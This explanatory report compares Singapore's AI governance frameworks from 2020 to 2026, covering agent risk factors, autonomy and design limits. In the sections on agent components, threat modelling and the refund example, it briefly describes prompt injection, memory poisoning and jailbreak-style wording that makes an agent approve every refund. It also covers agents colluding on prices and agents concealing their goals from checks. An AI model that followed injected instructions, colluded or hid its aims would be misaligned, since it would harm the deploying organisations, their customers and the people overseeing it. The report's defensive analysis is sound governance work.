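# How Singapore's 2026 agentic AI framework extends its earlier Model AI Governance Frameworks

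## Singapore's model frameworks for AI, 2018 to 2026

Singapore's Model AI Governance Frameworks are voluntary guidance documents for organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI). The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the country's data protection regulator, published the first in January 2019 and a revised edition a year later. A framework for generative AI followed in 2024, and one for AI agents in January 2026. The frameworks recommend steps to take before and after deploying an AI system, such as deciding who is responsible for its mistakes and how closely a person should check its output.

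"Model" in these titles means a template, not an AI model. The second edition of PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) is meant to fit every sector, business size and type of algorithm. Adopters tailor the measures to their own risks, and particular industries can add to them. PDPC turned common ethical principles into procedures that a company could follow. It did not write a new set of principles because several attempts at a universal set were already under way.

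### The organisations behind the frameworks

The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) administers the Personal Data Protection Act 2012. Section 5 of the Act designates the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) as the commission, so documents from PDPC and IMDA come from one institution acting in two capacities. IMDA is the statutory board that regulates and promotes Singapore's telecoms, media and digital industries.

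IMDA answers to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), which until 2024 was the Ministry of Communications and Information. Ministers launch the frameworks and sign their forewords but do not draft them. The AI Verify Foundation is a non-profit that IMDA set up in 2023 to involve companies in developing AI testing tools. It is named after AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit that IMDA and PDPC launched in 2022, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients.

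The issuing body has changed over the series. The 2020 framework presents PDPC as its author, with IMDA as its partner on the companion materials. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation issued the generative AI framework together, and IMDA alone issued the agentic one. PDPC is not even among the eight government agencies that IMDA thanks at the end of Version 1.5. IMDA is legally the PDPC, so the work did not move to a different body. Data protection did become less central, however. In 2020, one of PDPC's two stated objectives was to help organisations show that their practices aligned with data protection rules, including the Act. In the agentic framework, IMDA lists data breaches as one of five kinds of harm, alongside others such as mistaken actions and damage to connected systems.

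### Predictive AI, generative AI and agents

Each framework responds to a different stage of the technology. Predictive AI, which officials and lawyers in Singapore now tend to call "traditional AI", uses data about a case to produce a forecast, score or classification, such as the likelihood that a loan applicant will default. Generative AI produces new material, such as text, images or computer code, in response to a request. A language model is generative AI that works with text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next, and with enough training it can answer questions, summarise documents and write programs.

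An agent is software that uses a generative model to plan and take actions over several steps towards a goal set by a user. A chatbot can explain a refund policy, while an agent connected to the right systems can also pay the refund and update the customer's record. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), IMDA acknowledges that there is no consensus on what defines an agent and that some older kinds follow fixed rules. It limits its guidance to agents that run on generative models because these are the ones businesses are now adopting.

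The language model in such an agent reads its standing instructions and the user's goal, plans a series of steps, and calls tools to carry them out, such as a web browser, a database connection or a payment service. The model may also use memory, which is information stored from earlier exchanges or outside sources. Protocols, which are shared technical standards, let it communicate with tools and other agents. In Version 1.5, IMDA added two safeguards to this list of core components: controls, which limit what the agent can do, and logging, which records what it did.

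### The sequence of documents

| Date | Document | Issued by |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Discussion paper on AI and personal data | PDPC |
| 23 January 2019 | Model AI Governance Framework, first edition | PDPC, with IMDA |
| 21 January 2020 | Second edition ("the 2020 framework") | PDPC, with IMDA |
| January 2024 | Generative AI framework, draft for comment | IMDA and AI Verify Foundation |
| May 2024 | Generative AI framework, final | IMDA and AI Verify Foundation |
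| 22 January 2026 | Agentic framework, Version 1.0 | IMDA |
| 20 May 2026 | Agentic framework, Version 1.5 | IMDA |
| 5 June 2026 | Version 1.5, updated | IMDA |

The 2018 discussion paper proposed two principles that became the foundation of the 2020 framework. The first is that organisations using AI in decision-making should make sure the process is explainable, transparent and fair. PDPC admits that organisations cannot achieve this perfectly and asks them to come as close as they can. The second is that AI solutions should be "human-centric", which PDPC explains as putting people's interests, including their well-being and safety, first in design and use.

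Under these principles sit four areas of practice:

- **Internal governance structures and measures.** The organisation assigns roles and builds the risks of algorithmic decisions into its existing management.
- **Determining the level of human involvement in AI-augmented decision-making.** It works out what risk it will accept and how far a person should take part in each decision.
- **Operations management.** This covers the development, selection and upkeep of AI models, including the data that goes into them.
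- **Stakeholder interaction and communication.** The organisation plans what to tell the people its systems affect, and how to deal with them.

The first edition had the same areas, two of them under different titles. "Customer Relationship Management" became "Stakeholder interaction and communication" in 2020, partly because PDPC wanted organisations to consider staff and other parties as well as customers. The second edition also added industry examples to each section and included new measures on robustness, reproducibility and auditability. IMDA and PDPC worked with the World Economic Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution to prepare a self-assessment guide that organisations could use to compare their practices with the framework. A separate compendium of use cases replaced the single case in the first edition's annex.

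The minister's foreword to the 2020 edition mentions GPT-2, an early language model from the American company OpenAI, as a sign of how quickly AI was advancing. The guidance itself has little to do with text generators. PDPC defines AI by outputs such as predictions, recommendations and classifications, and its examples of AI decisions include medical diagnosis and product recommendations. Four years later, after chatbots had come into wide use, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation wrote a separate framework for systems that generate content. It has nine dimensions:

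- **Accountability:** how responsibility falls on the different companies that develop and supply a system.
- **Data:** the quality of training data, and the use of personal data and copyright material in it.
- **Trusted development and deployment:** baseline safety practices, and disclosure of what developers have done.
- **Incident reporting:** ways to report failures and correct them.
- **Testing and assurance:** checks by independent third parties, to common standards.
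- **Security:** new kinds of attack that generative models make possible.
- **Content provenance:** technical means, such as watermarks, of showing where a piece of content came from.
- **Safety and alignment research and development:** work on making models behave as people intend.
- **AI for public good:** wider access, public-sector use, training for workers and sustainability.

The 2024 framework has a wider agenda than the 2020 one. Several of its nine dimensions call for action by governments, model developers and researchers. A bank that buys a chatbot, for example, can do little about alignment research or global watermarking standards. Stephenson Harwood says the 2024 framework expands on the 2020 one and also aims to foster a broader trusted ecosystem.

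The agentic framework again focuses on the choices of a single organisation. Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of MDDI, announced it at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where Singapore had also released both editions of the original framework. Digital Policy Alert's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (Version 1.0)* (2026), an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, records that the ministry released the framework and IMDA developed it. The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build them in-house or buy them.

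MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists four dimensions, and IMDA kept all four in Version 1.5:

- **Assess and bound the risks upfront.** The organisation picks suitable tasks for agents and limits their autonomy and their access to tools and data.
- **Make humans meaningfully accountable.** It allocates responsibility and defines the points at which a person must approve an action.
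- **Implement technical controls and processes.** It builds in safeguards, tests the agent before release, and monitors it afterwards.
- **Enable end-user responsibility.** It tells users what an agent can do, and trains employees who work with one.

IMDA intends these as a cycle. If monitoring turns up an anomaly, the organisation should go back to its risk assessment and tighten the limits where necessary.

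MDDI promoted the document as the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for enterprises on deploying agents responsibly. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), another law firm's summary, calls it the first governance framework designed specifically for such agents. The ministry's narrower claim may well be right, but the broader one is hard to sustain because IMDA's footnotes cite a 2025 World Economic Forum paper on the evaluation and governance of agents.

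Version 1.5 came out four months after the first release and incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA added material on the risks of several agents working together and on choosing between types of control. It also added fourteen case studies, one of which applies the framework to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent.

The cover of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) now also carries the date 5 June 2026. In that update, IMDA added a two-page case study from the pharmaceutical company MSD, which sorts its agents into five levels and reviews the higher ones more strictly. IMDA also added MSD to the list of changes and replaced the link to the full OpenClaw study. The recommendations are the same as in the 20 May copy, so the two copies of Version 1.5 are interchangeable for most purposes, although page numbers after page 20 differ by two.

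On 7 October 2026, Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state at MDDI, said the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks to account for more autonomous systems (CNA, *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*, 2026). A week later, IMDA's chief executive announced a starter kit for testing agents. The ministry had promised such testing guidelines in January. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, connects the launch with reports of agents acting in unintended ways, and describes checks on the tools an agent used, the data it accessed and the decisions it made.

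### What the agentic framework builds on

In the executive summary of Version 1.5, IMDA describes the four dimensions as "building on our previous model governance frameworks". The plural suggests that the agentic framework builds on both earlier documents. But when IMDA explains the relationship in the body of the text, it names only the 2020 framework, saying that the agentic framework builds on its responsible AI practices for organisations. The footnote cites the second edition. At the January launch, MDDI also named the 2020 framework as the foundation of Version 1.0.

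IMDA does not cite the generative AI framework anywhere in Version 1.5, including the footnotes and the two-page annex of further reading, though the annex lists material from consultancies, software vendors and the *Harvard Business Review*. The closest reference is to the Starter Kit for Testing of LLM-Based Applications, a separate IMDA guide to testing software that runs on large language models (LLMs). IMDA recommends this guide as "previous guidance" that still applies to agents.

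The law firm Baker McKenzie presents the agentic framework as building on Singapore's instruments for both traditional and generative AI, and another firm, Stephenson Harwood, describes the 2020 and 2024 frameworks together as its background. This is a fair description of the series, and IMDA's use of the plural "frameworks" gives it some support, but IMDA specifically credits only the 2020 framework. IMDA does not explain why it omits the 2024 one. The reason is probably the audience, since the 2020 and 2026 documents both advise organisations that are deploying AI, while much of the 2024 document concerns what the whole industry and its regulators should do. Because of this omission, a theme that appears in both the 2024 and 2026 documents, such as security or third-party testing, may not have come from the 2024 framework.

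Much of the material specific to agents comes from outside the series. IMDA adapted its description of an agent from the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review of the risks of advanced AI. Its diagram of an agent's components draws on work by two Singapore government agencies, the Cyber Security Agency (CSA) and the Government Technology Agency (GovTech), and by the AI company Anthropic. For the levels of human involvement, IMDA refers readers to a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University instead of the 2020 framework's own scheme.

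## What each framework governs: decisions, content and actions

PDPC's 2020 framework covers decisions that organisations make with the help of AI. The 2024 framework covers generated content and the models that produce it, and the 2026 framework covers actions that software takes across several steps.

### The three definitions

In the 2020 framework, PDPC defines AI as technologies that simulate human traits, such as reasoning and planning, and "produce an output or decision (such as a prediction, recommendation, and/or classification)". The AI may advise a human decision-maker or decide alone. PDPC asks organisations to weigh the harm that a decision could cause to the person or organisation it is about. The framework mainly covers machine learning, where a model learns patterns from data, and excludes systems that consist purely of decision trees. It also excludes organisations whose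 off-the-shelf software happens to gain AI features in an update.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) defines generative AI as "AI models capable of generating text, images or other media types". It covers problems with the content, such as deepfakes and hallucination (a model's tendency to present false statements as fact). It also covers problems with the model itself, including the data its developer used and the tests it went through. Many of the problems with the model arise before a deployer has chosen a use for it.

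PDPC had described the 2020 framework as "algorithm-agnostic" and "technology-agnostic", but in a 2024 footnote, the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA presented it as best practice for traditional AI. IMDA still named it as the foundation for its agentic AI framework in 2026.

IMDA says an agent usually has "some degree of independent planning, decision-making, and action-taking" over several steps, towards a goal that the user defines. In Version 1.0, IMDA mentioned only planning and action, and limited the guidance to agents that run on language models. In Version 1.5, it added "decision-making" and extended the guidance to agents that run on generative AI models.

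*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), which reviews 21 peer-reviewed papers on the subject, treats the Version 1.0 wording as a working definition in a field that has no agreed one. Raji and Bashir group it with accounts that define an agent by its independent pursuit of a goal. Other accounts start from the idea that an agent acts for someone else, its principal. Raji and Bashir also contrast generative AI, which produces artefacts, with agentic AI, which works towards outcomes. The contrast is useful, but the two categories overlap because the outcome an agent works towards may itself be a document or a piece of code.

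### The parts of an agent

IMDA describes eight components. Any simple application that runs on a language model has the first three, and the next three let an agent handle more complex tasks. The last two are the safeguards added in Version 1.5.

- **Model.** IMDA calls the language model the agent's "brain". It may also handle images or other media.
- **Instructions.** These are commands in ordinary language that set the agent's role, abilities and limits. An example is a system prompt, the standing text that a model receives along with each request.
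- **Memory.** Storage may be short-term or long-term.
- **Planning and reasoning.** Developers usually train the model to do this.
- **Tools.** With these the agent can write to files and databases, control devices or carry out transactions. One agent can also serve as a tool for another.
- **Protocols.** The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent Protocol connects them to each other. Companies are also developing protocols for agents that buy and pay for things.
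- **Controls.** Access controls limit what an agent can see, use or change. Guardrails check its behaviour before, during or after an action. Some actions also need a person's approval.
- **Logging and monitoring.** Records of what the agent did help staff to find faults and establish who is accountable.

An agent may produce a plan that cannot achieve the task or that contradicts what the user meant. It may call a tool that does not exist, or call the right tool with the wrong input. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, and an agent with the necessary tools may then send confidential data to the attacker. An organisation may also use a protocol to connect its agent to an untrusted server that contains code to steal data.

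A model and tools are essential to an agent, but the two additions, controls and logging, are better understood as advice on what a deployer should build. IMDA says only that an agent "usually" has them. It also treats OpenClaw, the personal assistant in one of its case studies, as an agent, even though OpenClaw launched with limited security controls.

### Action-space and autonomy

Two agents with the same parts can differ greatly in what they can do. IMDA measures this on two scales from the World Economic Forum's 2025 paper on agents.

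An agent's action-space is the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. An agent with a narrow action-space works only in a sandbox, a sealed environment where its actions cannot affect any other system. A wider action-space may include the organisation's internal databases or, wider still, outside services. An agent that can change data also has a wider action-space than one that can only read it. Computer use agents have an especially large action-space because they operate a computer and browser much as a person does, without needing a purpose-built connection to each system.

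Autonomy is the degree to which an agent can decide how to act towards its goal. It depends on the agent's instructions and on how much people are involved. An agent told to use its own judgement has more autonomy than one that must follow a detailed standard operating procedure.

IMDA uses a software engineering agent to show how the scales combine:

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
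|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Can list the files in a directory but needs approval to read specific ones. Cannot write to files or use the web. | Can browse the web and read and change files, but only with approval at each step, under a fixed procedure, or both. |
| **More autonomy** | Can search and read any file to diagnose a problem. Cannot change files or reach external systems. | Can browse the web, write code, run tests and release features and fixes independently. |

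The scales give a deployer two ways to reduce risk. A company that wants an agent to investigate faults without interruption can leave the agent's autonomy high but remove its ability to change files. If the agent has to change files, the company can require approval for each change.

A single setting can affect either an agent's action-space or its autonomy. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, has "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules for external tools. A "deny" rule shrinks the action-space, while an "ask" rule leaves the action available but reduces autonomy.

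IMDA sets out four levels of human involvement. In "agent proposes, human operates", a person reviews and approves every action. In "agent and human collaborate", the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as any payment, and the person can take over or pause the work at any time. In "agent operates, human approves", the agent needs approval only at critical steps or after failures, so a payment might require approval only above a set amount. In "agent operates, human observes", the agent completes the task without approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

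IMDA's idea of autonomy combines freedom to choose the procedure with freedom from human approval, and an agent can have one without the other. One agent might devise its own plan but need approval for every action, while another might follow a fixed script without human oversight. IMDA would describe both as having limited autonomy in one respect, but they need different safeguards, an attentive reviewer for the first and a sound script for the second.

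### Harms from a single agent

IMDA lists the same five harmful outcomes in both versions. Erroneous actions include booking an appointment on the wrong date or writing flawed code. The damage depends on the setting. For example, a wrong medical appointment may affect someone's health, and attackers may exploit the flaw in the code. Unauthorised actions fall outside the agent's permitted scope, such as proceeding without an approval that company policy requires. Biased or unfair actions can occur when an agent selects suppliers, distributes grants or takes part in hiring.

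Data breaches may happen because of an attack or because an agent fails to recognise that information is sensitive. In Version 1.5, IMDA added that agents generally have greater access to data than other language model applications and can wrongly change it as well as leak it. The fifth harm is disruption to connected systems, such as when an agent deletes a company's live code or overwhelms an outside service with requests.

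The categories overlap. An agent that deletes live code disrupts a system, and the deletion may also be both a mistake and a breach of the agent's permissions. The overlap matters little in a checklist, but it would make incidents awkward to count under the five headings.

Some of the harms also have close precedents in the 2020 framework. PDPC illustrated bias with pymetrics, a company that assesses job applicants and tests its models for unequal pass rates between demographic groups. An agent that screens applicants can be unfair in the same way, but it may also reject them or schedule their interviews.

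### Harms from several agents

Organisations often divide work among several agents. IMDA describes three simple arrangements: a sequence, in which each agent's output becomes the next one's input; a supervisor that calls on specialist agents; and a swarm, in which agents work at the same time and hand tasks to one another. Dividing the work can improve safety because the organisation can set narrower permissions for each agent. In the OpenClaw case study, IMDA recommends using several agents with narrow rules rather than one "all-powerful" agent. But adding agents also adds interactions between them, which create new risks.

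In Version 1.0, IMDA warned that one agent's mistake could spread to others, as when a hallucinated inventory figure leads them to order too many goods, and that agents could compete or coordinate in unintended ways. In Version 1.5, it gave these risks their own section and added that a mistake can spread through the later steps of a single agent's work. It also warned that agents may act too quickly for anyone to stop them, and that constant approval requests can tire reviewers and encourage automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system.

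The section then turns to risks that arise between agents:

- **Agent sprawl.** An organisation creates agents without central management and ends up with old and new ones that may not work together.
- **Miscoordination.** Agents on the same task interpret the user's intent differently and work towards different goals.
- **Conflict.** Agents have incompatible goals. A customer support agent may offer refunds to settle complaints while a revenue protection agent blocks them.
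- **Collusion.** Agents coordinate although nobody told them to. Pricing agents at competing companies might observe each other's prices and settle on higher ones.
- **Emergent behaviour.** The agents together behave in ways that tests of each agent alone could not predict.

The evidence for these risks is uneven. Researchers have studied collusion between simpler pricing algorithms and are now studying it in agents that run on language models. IMDA illustrates conflict with a hypothetical example and acknowledges that researchers are still working out how far multi-agent systems create different kinds of risk.

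In *Agentic AI*, a commentary on Version 1.0, Chmura (2026) said the framework did not resolve questions about systemic risks beyond single organisations. The pricing example in Version 1.5 identifies one such risk but only partly addresses the concern, because a retailer that can inspect only its own pricing agent will struggle to tell collusion from an ordinary response to the market. IMDA says outcomes are harder to test and anticipate when agents cross organisational boundaries, especially if a deployer cannot see inside the other systems.

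### How much of this is new

Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications, and its software declines all applicants below a cut-off without human review. The software has acted, and those applicants have lost the chance of a loan.

PDPC's 2020 Model AI Governance Framework already covered systems that act without a person, so this ability does not distinguish agents from those earlier systems. The framework describes deployed applications as using a model's scores to "make decisions, solve problems and trigger actions". It says that a person should be able to review a "fully-autonomous decision" that may have a material effect on a consumer. It gives the example of the ride-hailing company Grab, whose software made over 5,000 trip allocations a minute without human review. It also discusses how to test a warehouse robot that picks up packages.

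Agents probably differ from earlier decision systems in their freedom to choose steps and tools. The designers of a bank's credit system fix what it does and in what order. It can approve or decline a loan, and the bank can estimate the harm from either kind of wrong answer before launch. A lending agent told to settle an application might instead search the web for the applicant, email an employer to confirm a salary, and then decline the loan. The email could reveal to the employer that the applicant is short of money. A review of the credit decision alone would miss this harm because it would happen before the decision.

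Even this freedom has precedents in PDPC's examples. A satellite navigation system plans a route, and an airline's software arranges a schedule from a model's forecasts. But those systems choose among options of one kind, such as roads or timetable slots. An agent that runs on a language model can choose between very different tools and write its own inputs for them, so its designers cannot list every likely sequence of steps in advance. This difference is one of degree, but it is large enough to justify separate guidance, because assessing one decision at a time does not cover an agent's intermediate steps.

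Many systems that companies call agents have little of this freedom. IMDA says that most agents in businesses combine fixed rules with some autonomy. In one of its case studies, Bank of Singapore uses agents to draft memos on the sources of customers' wealth. The agents extract information, write and check, but only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and they have no authority to make decisions. This is close to a combination of what the two earlier frameworks cover, since generated content feeds into a decision that a person makes. A deployer would learn more by placing such a system on IMDA's two scales than by deciding whether it counts as an agent.

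IMDA is not entirely consistent about whether agents bring new risks. In the body of the framework, it says that an agent's new components are new sources of risk but that "the risks themselves are familiar". It reasons that agents are software that runs on language models, so they inherit the weaknesses of ordinary software, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into an input field, and those of language models, such as hallucination. But in the executive summary, IMDA says that agents' greater capabilities bring "new risks". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks Unique to Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's reading of Version 1.0, takes up the second idea and describes the framework as a response to risks that existing governance may not address.

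For a single agent, "familiar" seems about right, because the underlying faults are known and only their effects change. A prompt injection that makes a chatbot write something offensive could make an agent send out customer records. The word fits groups of agents less well, but IMDA kept it in Version 1.5 while adding risks that researchers do not yet fully understand. A company can test each of its agents thoroughly and still not know how they will behave together. PDPC described a partly similar risk in 2020, when it warned that a widely used stock recommendation algorithm could lead investors to herd and make the market more volatile. But those investors were people following the same advice, while agents can respond to one another with no person in between.

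### What the scope leaves out

IMDA limits its guidance to agents built on generative models, which leaves out rule-based agents and those that use other kinds of neural network. Agents with other neural networks still come under the 2020 framework, which applies to machine learning in general but offers little guidance on software that chooses a long series of actions. Rule-based agents fit neither document well, because PDPC wrote the 2020 framework mainly for systems that learn from data. The gap for rule-based agents is probably less serious, since fixed rules are easier to inspect and test.

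The agentic framework also does not separately address loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Nor does it discuss agents that pursue their own goals. IMDA explains that an agent's plan might contradict the user's intent because of hallucination or misinterpretation. The framework comes closest to addressing loss of control in its section on monitoring, where IMDA advises organisations to consider termination and fallback solutions in the event of "catastrophic agentic malfunction or compromise".

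In the 2024 framework, the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA said that people's capacity to "align and control" generative AI must keep pace with its risks, including future catastrophic ones. They wanted tests to detect dangerous abilities early, and gave autonomous replication and "long horizon planning" as examples. In the 2026 framework, IMDA treats AI agents as ordinary business products and includes planning over several steps in their definition.

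The difference in audience explains some of this. Most deployers cannot study or change the goals a model acquires in training, and limits on tools and data work the same way whether an agent is mistaken or pursuing its own aim. How well other safeguards work depends on why the agent goes wrong. For example, IMDA suggests prompting an agent to reflect on whether its plan follows the user's instructions. That may catch a misunderstanding, but it would be much less reliable with an agent that was concealing its purpose.

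## Assessing risk and limiting what an agent can do

PDPC in 2020 and IMDA in 2026 both ask organisations to judge how likely a system is to cause harm and how serious the harm would be. PDPC asked them to use that judgement to decide how closely a person should oversee a decision, while IMDA asks them to use it to decide whether an agent suits the task and, if so, the least access and freedom it needs. The 2020 framework is the closest precedent because none of the nine dimensions of the 2024 framework deals specifically with a deployer's risk assessment.

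### The 2020 matrix

Under PDPC's method, an organisation first decides why it wants to use AI, for example to cut costs or make its decisions more consistent, and weighs that aim against the risks. Its corporate values, which may reflect the norms of the places where it operates, should guide this judgment. It then places the decision it wants to use AI for on a matrix by rating both the probability and the severity of harm as high or low. This covers harm to the person or organisation that the decision is about.

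PDPC leaves the definition of harm to each sector, since the harm from a wrong diagnosis in a hospital is very different from that of a wrong recommendation in a clothing shop. In its example, an online shop wants software to recommend food products based on customers' browsing and purchases. The severity of harm from a poor recommendation is low because the customer still decides whether to buy, so PDPC concludes that nobody needs to review the recommendations, however often they are wrong.

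PDPC calls this a simple illustration and suggests that organisations try the method on harder cases. The matrix would be less helpful there, because PDPC does not attach a level of oversight to each quadrant. For example, software that very rarely makes a mistake, but could badly injure someone when it does, belongs in the quadrant for high severity and low probability, but the matrix does not show how much oversight it needs. PDPC partly addresses this by separately recommending that a person be able to take control of a safety-critical system, or to shut it down safely where human control is not possible.

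In a footnote to the second edition, PDPC listed three considerations besides probability and severity: the nature of the harm (physical or intangible), whether the harm is reversible and the people affected can obtain recourse, and whether human involvement is feasible. For instance, a person cannot approve every order in high-speed financial trading and would be of little use approving each move of a driverless car.

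Human oversight may be impractical even when the other factors favour it. High-speed trading can lose a great deal of money before anyone notices, which is a reason to involve a person, but it moves too fast for a person to oversee. The 2020 matrix only helps organisations choose a level of oversight, so it is of little help in such cases. An agent that takes hundreds of steps an hour is similarly hard to oversee, and one alternative is to restrict which steps it can take.

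### The risk factors for agents

IMDA also treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact. But where PDPC had two broad judgements about a decision, IMDA has a list of ten factors, most of them features of the agent and the systems around it:

| Factor | Affects | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and use case | Impact | Summarises internal meetings | Carries out financial transactions |
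| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Sees only public information | Sees customers' personal data, especially if it can store the data between sessions |
| Access to external systems | Impact | Uses only sandboxed or internal tools | Sends data to outside services, which it could leak to or overload |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Reads a database, or has a few set tools | Changes the database, or can operate a whole computer |
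| Reversibility of actions | Impact | Schedules meetings | Sends emails to people outside the organisation |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Extracts action points from a transcript | Applies a nuanced data-sharing policy to outside requests |
| Exposure to external systems | Likelihood | Reads a knowledge base that trusted staff maintain | Reads the open web |
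| Outside provider or operator (**added in Version 1.5**) | Likelihood | The organisation built the agent and can see how it works | A vendor reveals little about how the agent works |
| System complexity (**added in Version 1.5**) | Likelihood | One agent works through a sequence | Several agents decide together or hand work to each other |

External systems appear twice because the danger runs in both directions: data may leak out, and an attacker's instructions may get in.

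Most of the 2026 framework's risk factors are design choices, so a company that finds a high risk can also identify something to change. For example, it can remove an agent's access to customer data. PDPC's 2020 matrix gives a deployer fewer options. A hospital cannot make a missed cancer less serious, so its main choice under the matrix is how closely doctors check the software.

Reversibility has moved from a footnote in 2020 to the main list of factors, but its meaning has narrowed. PDPC considered whether a person could recover from the harm and obtain recourse, whereas IMDA considers whether the organisation can undo a change to its data or systems, though it recognises that a change may be hard to undo if it triggers a contract or a sale. Undoing a change does not always undo the harm. If an agent wrongly cancels a medical appointment, the clinic can restore the booking in seconds,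 but the patient may already have missed the treatment. IMDA's factors omit both recourse and PDPC's distinction between physical and intangible harm. A deployer whose agent affects the public would do well to consider both.

Attacks are now a much larger part of the assessment. In its earlier framework, PDPC expressly left out catastrophic failure from cyber-attacks on organisations that depend heavily on AI. In the 2026 framework, IMDA recommends threat modelling, which means working out the specific ways an attacker might compromise a system. An attacker might plant false information in an agent's memory, misuse its tools or take over its permissions. For complicated systems, IMDA suggests taint tracing, which means mapping every workflow to see where untrusted data could travel. The aim is to identify particular sequences of events so that the company can choose a safeguard for each.

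IMDA gives no weights or thresholds for its factors, so two companies could assess the same agent and reach different conclusions. Adding up scores would count some factors twice, because system complexity partly consists of others on the list, such as a complex task combined with high autonomy. With outside providers, a vendor's secrecy makes the buyer's estimate of the likelihood of failure less reliable, though it does not make failure more likely. A careful buyer would assume a higher likelihood until the vendor supplied evidence for a lower one.

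The assessment may also show that a company should not use an agent. IMDA says that some tasks are better suited to deterministic workflows, in which ordinary software follows the same steps every time. In 2020, PDPC similarly advised organisations to consider alternatives to AI if the cost of using it ethically exceeded the expected benefits.

### Limits by design

Once a company has found a suitable task for an agent, IMDA advises it to set limits at the planning stage on the agent's tools and data, its autonomy and the scope of the damage it can cause. This step has been in the framework since Version 1.0 and is the largest departure from the 2020 method, in which companies went straight from assessing the risk to choosing a level of human oversight.

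For tools and data, IMDA recommends least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the access required for its task. For example, a coding assistant that already has the latest software documentation may not need to search the web. Removing the search tool would also remove one way for an attacker to feed it instructions. Companies can also divide agents by function. If one agent runs the IT helpdesk and another answers staff questions about pay and leave, the helpdesk agent doesn't need access to salary data.

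IMDA suggests limiting an agent's autonomy with standard operating procedures like those companies already write for routine work. It cites Grab, which built a framework for agents around such procedures. How much a procedure limits an agent depends on how the company enforces it. The model may skip or misread a step if the procedure is only text in the agent's instructions, but it cannot skip one if ordinary software runs the steps in order and calls the model only within each step.

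To contain the damage from a malfunction, IMDA recommends running agents in closed environments with limited access to networks and data, particularly when they execute code. It also wants companies to be able to take an agent offline, which extends PDPC's earlier advice on shutting down safety-critical systems to agents in general. An agent is harder to switch off than a model that makes one prediction at a time, because it may be halfway through a task. For example, it may have sent a payment without recording it, and someone then has to find and repair the unfinished work.

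In Version 1.5, IMDA advises companies to prefer deterministic limits, which work the same way every time. For example, access controls can make a tool impossible for an agent to call. A prompt telling the agent not to use the tool is not deterministic, because the model may not follow it. Where a company has to rely on weaker limits, IMDA recommends adding monitoring or human review.

This is sound advice, but deterministic limits have drawbacks. They block useful actions along with harmful ones, so the coding assistant without web search cannot check whether its documentation is out of date. They are also better at controlling which tools an agent uses than what it does with them. A company can easily stop an agent from sending email, but it would find it much harder to write a fixed rule that lets the agent email customers and blocks every message containing something confidential.

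### An invented example: the refund agent

Suppose a shop's refund agent handles 2,000 requests a day and wrongly pays ten of them. The shop sells goods worth up to S$5,000, so without a cap those errors could cost it S$50,000 a day. If the shop caps the agent's refunds at S$100 in its payment software and sends larger ones to an employee, the agent may still make ten errors a day, but they will cost at most S$1,000 in total.

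The cap lowers the impact of each mistake but doesn't make the agent more accurate. The risk left after safeguards, called residual risk, includes the S$1,000 a day and some harms that are harder to measure in money. The agent may wrongly refuse refunds, and the cap doesn't help those customers. The employee who handles the larger refunds will also make some mistakes.

The S$1,000 figure also holds only if the error rate stays at 0.5%. If a fraudster found wording that made the agent approve every request, and shared it widely, 2,000 refunds of S$100 would cost S$200,000 in a day. A limit on each refund is therefore a poor defence against many errors with the same cause. The shop could also limit the daily total, or automatically take the agent offline when refunds rise suddenly.

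IMDA says that some residual risk will always remain, and leaves each organisation to decide whether it is tolerable. PDPC also left organisations to set their own risk appetite, but advised them to document the process in a risk impact assessment and review it periodically, partly so that they could respond to challenges from individuals and regulators. A written record is useful because the organisation that accepts a risk does not always bear it. A shop loses money when its agent pays customers too much, but customers lose money when the agent wrongly refuses to pay them, so a shop that counted only its own losses would underestimate the residual risk.

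### How three companies set their limits

Dayos, a Singapore-based business automation company, replaced its IT ticketing software with an agent that handles every internal request. IMDA uses this as a case study in Version 1.5. Before the launch, Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It used the scores to sort the ticket types into three tiers.

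| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Proposes a solution and carries it out once the user confirms. No engineer takes part, but a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Investigates and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. |
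| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Releases of live software, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing. People do the work. |

These questions are closer to PDPC's 2020 factors than to IMDA's list. One is about severity, which is an axis of the 2020 matrix, and the other two match items in the matrix's footnote. None of the three questions is about likelihood. That may be sensible for a new agent, because a company can judge how bad a mistake would be long before it knows how often the agent makes one.

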